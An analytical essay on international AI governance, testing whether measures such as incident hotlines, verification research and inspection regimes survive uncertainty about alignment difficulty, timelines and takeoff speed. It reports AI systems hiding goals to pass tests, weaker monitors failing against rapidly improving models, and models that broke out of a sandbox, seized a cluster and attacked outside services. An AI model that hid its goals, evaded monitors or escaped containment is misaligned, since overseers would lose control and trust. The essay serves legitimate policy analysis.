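# Do AI measures that suit every level of alignment difficulty also suit every timeline and takeoff speed?

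## What makes an AI measure robust to alignment difficulty, and why is speed a separate test?

International AI measures are steps governments take together to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Some, such as a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, restrict developers. Others restrict almost no one and mainly help governments gather information and communicate. Four measures belong to this milder group: incident channels (hotlines governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents); research on verification (how parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it); a shared science of testing AI systems; and standing international institutions.

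These four measures are attractive because they look useful however hard it proves to keep highly capable AI under control, and nobody knows how hard that will be. But a measure takes time to build and more time to take effect, and nobody knows how much time there will be.

### The three unknowns

All this planning concerns the arrival of transformative AI. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where it means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Three quantities matter most here. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make highly capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. The *timeline* is the time from now until transformative AI arrives, with "short" meaning within about five years and "long" meaning decades. *Takeoff speed* is how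 quickly capability rises once AI systems do most AI research, with "abrupt" meaning weeks or months and "gradual" meaning years. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* calls such quantities "strategic parameters" because they largely decide which interventions are appropriate or even viable. It lists timelines, the trajectory of progress and the difficulty of alignment as separate entries.

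Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI in each. At level 1, almost nothing special is necessary, and even superhuman systems do the common-sense version of what people ask. If a firm tells such a system to cut its electricity bill, the system renegotiates the contract and leaves the heating on. The remaining danger comes from people. Stephen Casper points out in *Avoiding Perpetual Risk from TAI* that a powerful AI that is well aligned with a terrorist's goals is very bad news.

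From level 8 up, systems pass their developers' tests while hiding their goals, and a sudden jump in capability then makes every existing alignment technique obsolete. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, describes a world near this end of the scale. MIRI expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

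Researchers do not agree on how difficult alignment is. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In the same article Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, warned that the field is still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger had made this point more fully in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which borrows a scale of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks current models are pretty well aligned, doubts that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, and sees little evidence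 so far against the Apollo level. Researchers have so far dealt with problems where a person can read the record and see what went wrong, and have hardly faced the problem of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. A government that wants to act today therefore has to do so without knowing the level of difficulty, which is why there is demand for robust measures.

Views on timelines differ even more. Paul Christiano, a former head of the US AI Safety Institute who now sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI much better than humans at almost everything. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." The two estimates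 differ partly because Christiano is dating a capability, while Narayanan is dating its effects on the world, which have to wait until firms and institutions change how they work. A measure against loss of control needs to be in place before the capability arrives.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a project that writes detailed AI scenarios, measures takeoff from a "superhuman coder" to wildly superhuman capabilities. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast considers whether better software could cover most of that distance within months or years. In an abrupt takeoff, a company might hand its research over to AI systems in March and have a system that no human can understand by September. In a gradual takeoff, the same progress takes perhaps eight years, and regulators can examine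 several generations of systems along the way.

### Two definitions of robustness

A robust measure does more good than harm in every scenario in a stated set. There are two ways to make this definition precise, and they can give different results.

*S* is the set of scenarios, and *V*(*m*, *s*) is the value of the outcome if governments adopt measure *m* and scenario *s* turns out to be true. A measure *dominates* doing nothing over *S* if *V*(*m*, *s*) is at least as high as *V*(nothing, *s*) for every *s* in *S*, and higher for at least one. This test doesn't require assigning probabilities to the scenarios, which is convenient because experts disagree widely about them.

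Taken literally, though, dominance is too strict. Every measure costs something, if only the salaries of a few diplomats, so a measure that makes no difference in one scenario is slightly worse than nothing there and fails. It is also too lenient, because beating inaction is a low bar when something far better was on offer. *Low regret* deals with both complaints. The regret of a measure in a scenario is the value of the best available option there minus the value of the measure:

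regret(*m*, *s*) = max over options *a* of *V*(*a*, *s*) − *V*(*m*, *s*)

A measure has low regret over *S* if this number is small in every scenario of *S*. A measure can therefore waste a few salaries in some scenarios and still have low regret, but not if it misses a chance to prevent a disaster in even one.

Under both definitions, a measure must pass for every member of *S*. Adding members to *S* can make a passing measure fail, but it can never make a failing measure pass. A claim that a measure is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names the set.

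### Four measures that suit easy and hard alignment

Take first the smallest useful set, in which alignment is either easy or hard and nothing else varies.

An incident channel helps in the easy world because people can still misuse AI and machines can still break. If criminals in one country use an AI system to attack another country's power grid, a prompt call may stop the victim from blaming the wrong government. In the hard world, the channel helps when a system has escaped its developer and is copying itself onto servers abroad, because the government receiving the call needs to know that this is not an attack and what to switch off.

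If alignment is easy, verification research helps by reducing some of the mistrust between rivals. Two governments that can check each other's promises about, say, military uses of AI have less reason to assume the worst. If alignment is hard, they may need to stop or slow AI development, and *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) regards effective verification as essential to any such halt. The paper also warns that a verification system may give one side a strategic advantage, which is a risk whether alignment is easy or hard.

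The case for shared evaluation science is the most fully developed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and describes what better ways of judging a system's safety would do in each. In the optimistic scenario, researchers could use them to show that safe systems are safe. In the intermediate one, they would be essential to ensuring that the remaining risk is low, and in the pessimistic one, researchers could use them to convince everybody else that the problem is insoluble. Anthropic also notes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, a test that a deceptive model could pass would do harm by certifying the model as safe. The argument therefore supports research into what tests can and cannot detect more strongly than it supports any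 particular test.

Standing institutions give governments a place to agree on rules against misuse and share what they learn from accidents. If alignment is hard, the same staff and procedures could oversee limits on compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. Martin, Bullock and Katzke see a further use if alignment is moderately difficult, when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous but still needs a quick response.

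People who expect very different futures also accept that such measures exist. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their argument, lists four categories of policy they favour, one of which is interventions that help regardless of AI's trajectory.

### Two measures that do not

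A long moratorium and a race for a decisive lead illustrate the contrast. In a moratorium, governments jointly halt frontier development. Martin, Bullock and Katzke discuss one proposal for a twenty-year halt. In a race, one country or alliance speeds up to reach aligned transformative AI before its rivals, then uses its position to keep everyone safe. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that people often cite the prospect of an advantage no rival could match when they argue against calls for a moratorium.

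If alignment is very hard, the race is what Martin, Bullock and Katzke call a "suicide race", because it makes no difference who builds a system that nobody can control. A moratorium is then preferable. If alignment is easy, the winner of the race might at least be able to hold off terrorists and other misusers, while a twenty-year moratorium would withhold cures and wealth to avoid a problem that developers could have solved. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) goes further, arguing that drastic interventions that presuppose uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) makes the related criticism that attempts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single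 chokepoint.

Martin stated the general problem in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which argues that strategies that are beneficial or even necessary in an easy world can cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. Compared with such strategies, a hotline looks very attractive. Invented numbers illustrate how much its appeal depends on which scenarios are considered. Each cell gives an option's value relative to doing nothing.

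| Option | Easy alignment, gradual takeoff | Hard alignment, gradual takeoff | Hard alignment, abrupt takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident channel | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Long moratorium, already in force | −6 | +10 | +10 |
| Race for a decisive lead | +3 | −10 | −10 |

Over the two gradual scenarios, the incident channel is the only option that dominates doing nothing. It also has the smallest worst-case regret, at 8 points, against 9 for the moratorium, 10 for doing nothing and 20 for the race. If we add the abrupt scenario, and assume that the same channel does slight harm there because governments relied on it and prepared nothing faster, it no longer dominates doing nothing. Its worst-case regret rises to 11 points, more than that of doing nothing, and the moratorium now has the smallest.

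The table treats the options as exclusive, which overstates the regret of choosing a hotline when governments can also have a moratorium. In that case, the regret of adding the hotline is only its cost plus any harm it does. The larger figures matter when measures compete for something scarce, such as a minister's attention or the one agreement that two hostile governments are likely to sign this decade.

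### Why speed needs tests of its own

Speed needs a separate test because Martin's scale ranks techniques by how much they can handle, not by how soon they will be ready. A technique that is ten years away would be ready in time in a world with thirty years left, but too late in a world with three. Defining a hard problem as one that people cannot solve in the time available would mix up how much a technique must handle with how long people have to develop it.

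Alignment difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed are probably correlated, however. Martin, Bullock and Katzke expect longer timelines to go with slower takeoff. On Martin's earlier scale of alignment difficulty, levels 8 and above assume a sudden leap in capability, so abrupt takeoff is more or less built into much of the hard end. Explanations of how a hotline would help if alignment is hard usually assume that officials have time to use it. If hard alignment and abrupt takeoff tend to occur together, those explanations describe the less likely hard-alignment scenarios.

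Two tests separate the questions. The *lead-time test* belongs to timelines. A measure's lead time runs from the start of work on it until governments can use it, and the measure passes if that is shorter than the time left before they need it. The *response-time test* belongs to takeoff speed. Response time is what a finished measure needs to detect a crisis, reach a decision and act on it, and the measure passes if these three steps together take less time than the crisis does, counted from the first visible sign until the damage is beyond repair. An abrupt takeoff shortens the crisis, because a system that has slipped out of control on Monday may be a more capable system by Friday. (Crises can be short for other reasons too: a cyberattack may be over in an hour in the most gradual takeoff imaginable.)

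Suppose that transformative AI is four years away and that takeoff, once it starts, lasts ten weeks. Governments set up an international commission to investigate serious AI incidents and recommend what to do. Founding it takes one year, so it passes the lead-time test with three years to spare. But it fails the response-time test because each inquiry takes six months, and its report on the first alarming incident would appear long after the takeoff had ended. If takeoff lasted five years, the commission would pass both tests. Now suppose that the same governments decide to build a remote cut-off into every advanced AI chip. It would act within minutes, which is fast enough to pass the response-time test. However, they need ten years to design it, agree on who may use it and replace the chips already in service, so it fails the lead-time test. It would pass both tests if transformative AI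 were twenty years away.

In his interview with Patel, Christiano worries that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong, or to react properly. Martin, Bullock and Katzke call a moratorium's relation to takeoff speed somewhat paradoxical. The prospect of a very fast takeoff is a main reason for wanting a moratorium, but it would also reduce the time governments have to reach consensus and put enforcement in place.

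A measure that passes both tests could be in place when needed and could take effect, but its value still depends on what it does. A measure that fails either test is usually useless, which matters little if it required few resources but is harmful if people had relied on it. Long timelines make the lead-time test easy to pass, but whatever governments finish early has to keep working and stay funded until they need it.

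## How soon and how abruptly could transformative AI arrive?

Whether a measure passes the lead-time and response-time tests depends on when transformative AI arrives and how long the takeoff then lasts. Nobody can observe either in advance. Forecasters estimate both mainly from how much AI systems already contribute to AI research, because automating that research is the most likely way for steady progress to become abrupt.

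### The measurements of late 2026

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model may take only minutes to do them.

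In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate held, models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028. If the doubling time were seven months, they would reach a working year in mid-2030.

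In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift each milestone by only a little over four months. Errors in the growth rate affect forecast dates far more than errors in the horizons' level.

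A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire with no background knowledge. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed automated tests. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

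Anthropic gave evaluators access to internal data on training, benchmark scores and staff productivity for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluators also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material has more than one plausible interpretation.

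Public data give a less clear picture. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress can evidently speed up because people, not AI, invent a better training method. As of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarking showed no further speed-up. In Mowshowitz's view, this is because the recent acceleration is visible only when one includes models that companies use internally and have not released. If that is right, governments that rely on public benchmarks will learn of a takeoff late, and every response time has to include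 that delay.

### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has revised its forecast dates repeatedly this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would sooner keep than its human software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would be better off relying on AI alone than employing the best human researchers without AI.

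In a heavily redacted report on Anthropic, METR then guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The time that a government could count on had shrunk in under three months from a little over two years to about one, mainly because of this one report.

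Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The companies' own targets are a little later. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Thomas Kwa's simple eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa made that estimate before most of this year's evidence was available.

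These forecasts share the weakness of relying on a guess about which point on a trend corresponds to automation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, but this still requires guessing how large the speed-up must be before humans are no longer needed.

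### How automated research could make the rise abrupt

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and presents it as possible but not inevitable. The route there starts with AI systems writing the code for experiments, so that researchers can test more ideas in a week. Next, the systems become good at choosing which experiments to run, a skill that researchers call taste. A company can then expand its research staff by running more copies. The copies' discoveries go into the next model, which is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. This loop doesn't have to wait for new factories, because a better algorithm often runs on chips the company already owns.

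Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on two opposing effects. A better model does more research per month, but each improvement takes more research than the last because people and machines find the easy ideas first. A single number, *k*, can represent the balance: the time that one doubling of capability takes, divided by the time that the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *k* stays constant, then

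time for the *n*th doubling = 12 × *k*^(*n* − 1) months

The first year is the same whether *k* is 0.7 or 1.3. With *k* = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes about two weeks and all ten take a little over three years, while with *k* = 1.3 the tenth doubling alone takes more than ten years.

Economists have tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarise a paper they wrote on it with seven colleagues. They write that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in model capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. Their parameter estimates are a very rough first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts.

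The bottleneck that economists have studied most is compute for experiments. A thousand brilliant researchers with one computer between them will spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for research output *Y* made from compute *K* and cognitive labour *L*. With equal weights, it is

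*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose that automation multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, research output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further than that limit of double. If σ is 1, output rises tenfold, and if σ is 2, about thirtyfold. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour substitutes easily for compute in the first version, but when the฀second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements and the intelligence explosion stalls. Data from four companies are too limited to settle which version is right, and they end before AI began to do much of the research.

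More recent figures suggest that a large increase in code output has led to a much smaller increase in overall progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note METR published in July, Kwa infers from this that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The company's overall progress is estimated to be 1.7 times as fast. These figures come from different months and rest on different assumptions, so they are only roughly comparable.

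Training data could also run short, and tasks that are hard to score may be another obstacle. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. A program can't readily score the choice of a research direction, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. In this picture, a new model brings a burst of easy improvements, after which progress again depends on people until a more capable model appears.

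But an acceleration may still do damage before a bottleneck ends it. Suppose AI systems compress three years of progress into six months, and a shortage of compute then brings the pace back to normal. An economist might call this a fizzle, but it is an abrupt takeoff for an international commission that takes six months to finish an inquiry, because three years of progress would occur during a single inquiry.

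### The case for slower progress

The best recent evidence against imminent takeoff comes from AI companies' records of how AI performs in their own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's records with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, and requiring success 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times as long as the central estimates for real research of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

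OpenAI interpreted its data more hopefully. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), published two months after the post that set OpenAI's 2028 goal, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The two readings are compatible, because agents that fail one in five 12-minute tasks but complete almost half of tasks ten or twenty times longer are presumably failing for reasons other than length. The agents may lack context that every employee has, or some tasks may be impossible (an objection Naam discusses).

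This unreliability matters more when failures take longer and cost more to detect. A company can run an agent five times and keep the best attempt if a test exposes bad results within minutes. But if a poor choice of research direction becomes apparent only after three months of expensive experiments, 46% is far too low, and humans will have to keep supervising. Naam's figures are therefore strongest as evidence against the forecasts in which AI runs research alone by the end of 2027.

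They give less support to timelines of several decades. Going from 12 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take four years, and even at one doubling a year, AI would get there by about 2040. Anyone who expects transformative AI much later than that has to believe either that progress will slow considerably or that the world will be slow to use what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, which doesn't depend on any benchmark. Their argument is good for economic effects but less reassuring for AI research, because AI companies are the first to use their own models and need nobody's permission to adopt a new one.

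### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI advances, above all through automated AI research. The signatories wanted the capacity to do this, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. The letter gave no specific justification for the three claims behind it, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, identified them and examined the evidence for each.

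The first claim is that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. IFP considers this uncertain but finds empirical support for it. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. The experiment had a numerical score, so it is weaker evidence about work where nobody can measure success. IFP also relied on a doubling time of roughly seven months for time horizons, and METR's newer figure makes the claim more plausible. The effect of full automation is less clear. IFP notes that it might only allow capabilities to keep growing at their present rate, for instance if new ideas become harder to find as AI gets better at finding them.

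IFP can't rule out that automating AI research would pose serious risks, but judges that this claim rests more on qualitative arguments. Automation could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and could reduce human oversight. IFP points out that companies already sometimes struggle to control new models. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services. This incident shows that containment can fail at today's pace of development, but not how much more often it would fail if a new generation of models arrived every month.

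The third claim, that building the option to pace is a good response, is the hardest to judge because "pacing" could refer to many policies. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which analysts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its compute and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP's main argument for preparing now is that a frightened public would otherwise demand something cruder after an accident, such as a ban on data centres. It favours steps that would have few downsides if the risks turn out to be low.

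People who doubt the first claim can accept that reasoning but will be in less of a hurry. Governments have time to study thresholds if full automation is ten years away, but if the November forecasts are right, they have about a year to decide what to count, who counts it and what happens when somebody exceeds the limit.

### Is speed independent of alignment difficulty?

Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are probably correlated, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some of the reasons. This rough research note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It is meant to help people decide which of these futures to work on, but several of its arguments are about how the futures differ.

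Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if it comes later. AI could improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest, and AI is likely to automate the faster processes earlier, so an early takeoff would run mainly on software, whereas a late one would depend more on building factories. Takeoff would also be both later and slower if each step towards greater intelligence is difficult and expensive, because this would slow progress both before and after AI can automate research.

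Forethought's correlation is a tendency, and a sudden breakthrough could be an exception to it. Suppose current methods stop improving in 2028, but companies keep building data centres, and in 2042 somebody finds a much better algorithm. The takeoff would then come late and could be very abrupt, because the chips would already be there.

Forethought also argues that a faster takeoff makes an AI takeover more likely. The most promising safeguards use trusted weaker models to restrain untrusted stronger ones. The weaker models monitor the stronger ones, help train them, secure important computer systems and contribute to alignment research. This works best when the capability gap between the two is small. If capabilities jump within a few weeks, the trusted models may be supervising models they can't understand, and the humans in charge have less time to notice.

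This argument shows that speed makes any given level of alignment difficulty more dangerous, but not that alignment is intrinsically harder in fast worlds. Alignment could even be easier if transformative AI arrives soon, because that AI will probably descend from today's relatively favourable models. These models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values before developers train them to act on those values. Forethought contrasts them with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games, which would be much harder to teach human goals. A system that arrives in 2045 might work quite differently from today's models. Forethought regards this as the most convincing counterpoint, but still thinks overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

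So short timelines and abrupt takeoff probably go together, while the link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is uncertain even in its direction. If timelines are short, a measure that needs eight years to build and six months to act would fail the lead-time test. Building it faster would not be enough, because takeoff would probably also be too abrupt for a measure that takes six months to act. And because the link between speed and difficulty is uncertain, a government can't infer how fast events will move from how hard alignment looks. Even if results on today's models are encouraging, takeoff could last only ten weeks.

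### Three strategies across difficulty and timelines

Martin, Bullock and Katzke's comparison of governance strategies is a rare attempt to vary alignment difficulty and timelines together. Two of their strategies, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium, are the race for a decisive lead and the long halt discussed above. In the third, Cooperative Development, companies and governments keep developing AI under regulation, but none of them seeks a permanent lead. They use AI to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems spread.

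They drew the strategies from the literature and from conversations with experts, then judged which was preferable at each combination of timeline and difficulty, using Martin's ten levels. Their main results look roughly like this:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
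| Moderate (levels 4–7) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic Advantage or Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard (levels 8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, at least under ten years | Cooperative Development |

Each row keeps alignment difficulty the same and varies the timeline. Even when alignment is easy, Cooperative Development is not viable on very short timelines, because the incentives to race or break agreements are too strong and defences take time to spread. When alignment is very hard, a moratorium is the only viable choice on short timelines, but with more than twenty years available, researchers may find a safer kind of AI, and a halt now could waste political support that governments will need later. In the right-hand column, the choice is the same at every level of difficulty.

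The comparison consists of structured judgements, without probabilities or estimates of how many lives or how much wealth is at stake, and other experts might fill in the cells differently. To isolate the effect of the two variables, Martin, Bullock and Katzke assume the reader starts roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they concede is unrealistic. They also assume all three are feasible in principle, although they consider Cooperative Development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. Someone who thinks a race would probably lead to war would have reason to rate Strategic Advantage lower in every cell.

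A ranking is also not enough to calculate regret, because it doesn't show how far apart the options are. A government could safely adopt Cooperative Development everywhere if it is only slightly worse than a moratorium in the bottom-left cell, but not if the difference is human extinction. The comparison also has no separate axis for takeoff speed, since takeoff speed mostly moves with the timeline. The table therefore doesn't cover a government that expects transformative AI in three years followed by a gradual takeoff, or in thirty years followed by an abrupt one.

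## What is a measure worth if it may be finished too late?

Only someone who knows when transformative AI will arrive and how long takeoff will last can say for certain whether a measure passes the lead-time and response-time tests. A government that knows neither can still estimate the probability that a measure passes each test, and use those probabilities to estimate its expected value. The result will be rough, but the calculation shows which assumptions determine whether a slow, powerful measure is better than a quick, modest one.

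### A simple model

The expected value of a measure is

*EV* = *F* × *A* × *B* + *S* − *C* − *H*

*F* is the chance that governments finish the measure in time. *A* is the chance that it can take effect within the crisis, given that they finish it, and *B* is the good it then does. *S* is the value of partial completion and side benefits, such as trained staff or better relations between rivals. *C* is the cost, and *H* is the expected harm, such as when officials rely on a measure that then fails.

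An example with invented numbers compares a hotline with an inspection regime, under which inspectors check large data centres in rival countries. It sets *S*, *C* and *H* to zero for simplicity. Suppose there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives within six months, a 40% chance that it arrives within four years, and a 60% chance that takeoff is gradual. The hotline takes six months to set up, so *F* is 0.95. It acts within a day, which is fast enough for either kind of takeoff, so *A* is 1. With a benefit of 1, the hotline scores 0.95. The inspection regime takes four years to build and can act in time only if takeoff is gradual, so *F* and *A* are both 0.6. It scores 0.36 if its benefit is the same as the hotline's, and 1.8 if its benefit is five times as large.

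Now suppose AI is likely to come sooner, with a 10% chance of arriving within six months and a 75% chance within four years. The hotline's value drops only slightly, to 0.90, but the regime's falls to 0.25 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.75, so the hotline is now worth more.

The factor of five is as uncertain as the dates. To match the hotline, the regime's benefit must be 2.6 times as large under the 40% forecast and 6 times as large under the 75% forecast. Someone who thinks the regime's benefit would be ten times as large should prefer it under both forecasts.

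Both forecasts are within the range of current opinion. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, with a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The inspection regime would score at least 2.4 on his figures. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, gave about 25% for full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, which is a little faster than the 40% forecast. Both wrote in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves even less time than the 75% forecast.

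Ord uses the same reasoning to decide whether to write books. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and a one-in-five chance that this is too late leaves it with 80% of its expected value. That is a smaller loss than people tend to imagine, and it often won't change which option is best, because one option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

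Whether a measure is useful when partly complete can matter as much as the dates. Suppose that one-fifth of the regime's benefit comes from a register of large data centres, which takes a year to compile, and that under the 75% forecast AI has a 20% chance of arriving within that year. The register is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48 and the remaining four-fifths of the regime 0.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.60. The total of 1.08 exceeds the hotline's 0.90 because governments no longer have to wait four years for all of the benefit, even though the finished regime is the same.

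### Slow measures belong to the worlds in which they are finished

The example so far treats takeoff speed as independent of the arrival date, which it probably isn't, since early arrival and abrupt takeoff tend to go together. Suppose takeoff is gradual with probability 0.8 if AI arrives after more than four years and 0.3 if it arrives sooner. Under the 40% forecast, the overall chance of a gradual takeoff is still 0.6, but the inspection regime's score rises from 1.8 to 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.4.

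The score rises because *A* now covers only the worlds where the regime is finished in time. A regime that takes four years to build is useless if AI arrives in two, however gradual the takeoff, and *F* already includes that failure. Using the overall 0.6 for *A* would penalize the regime a second time in those worlds, because early takeoffs tend to be abrupt. A government should therefore ask how fast takeoff would be in the worlds where the inspectors are ready.

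| Invented forecast | Hotline | Inspection regime, speed independent of date | Inspection regime, late arrival 80% gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% within six months, 40% within four years | 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10% within six months, 75% within four years | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Under the 75% forecast, the correlation is enough to put the regime ahead again. A government could therefore accept an alarming forecast and still have reason to begin a slow measure.

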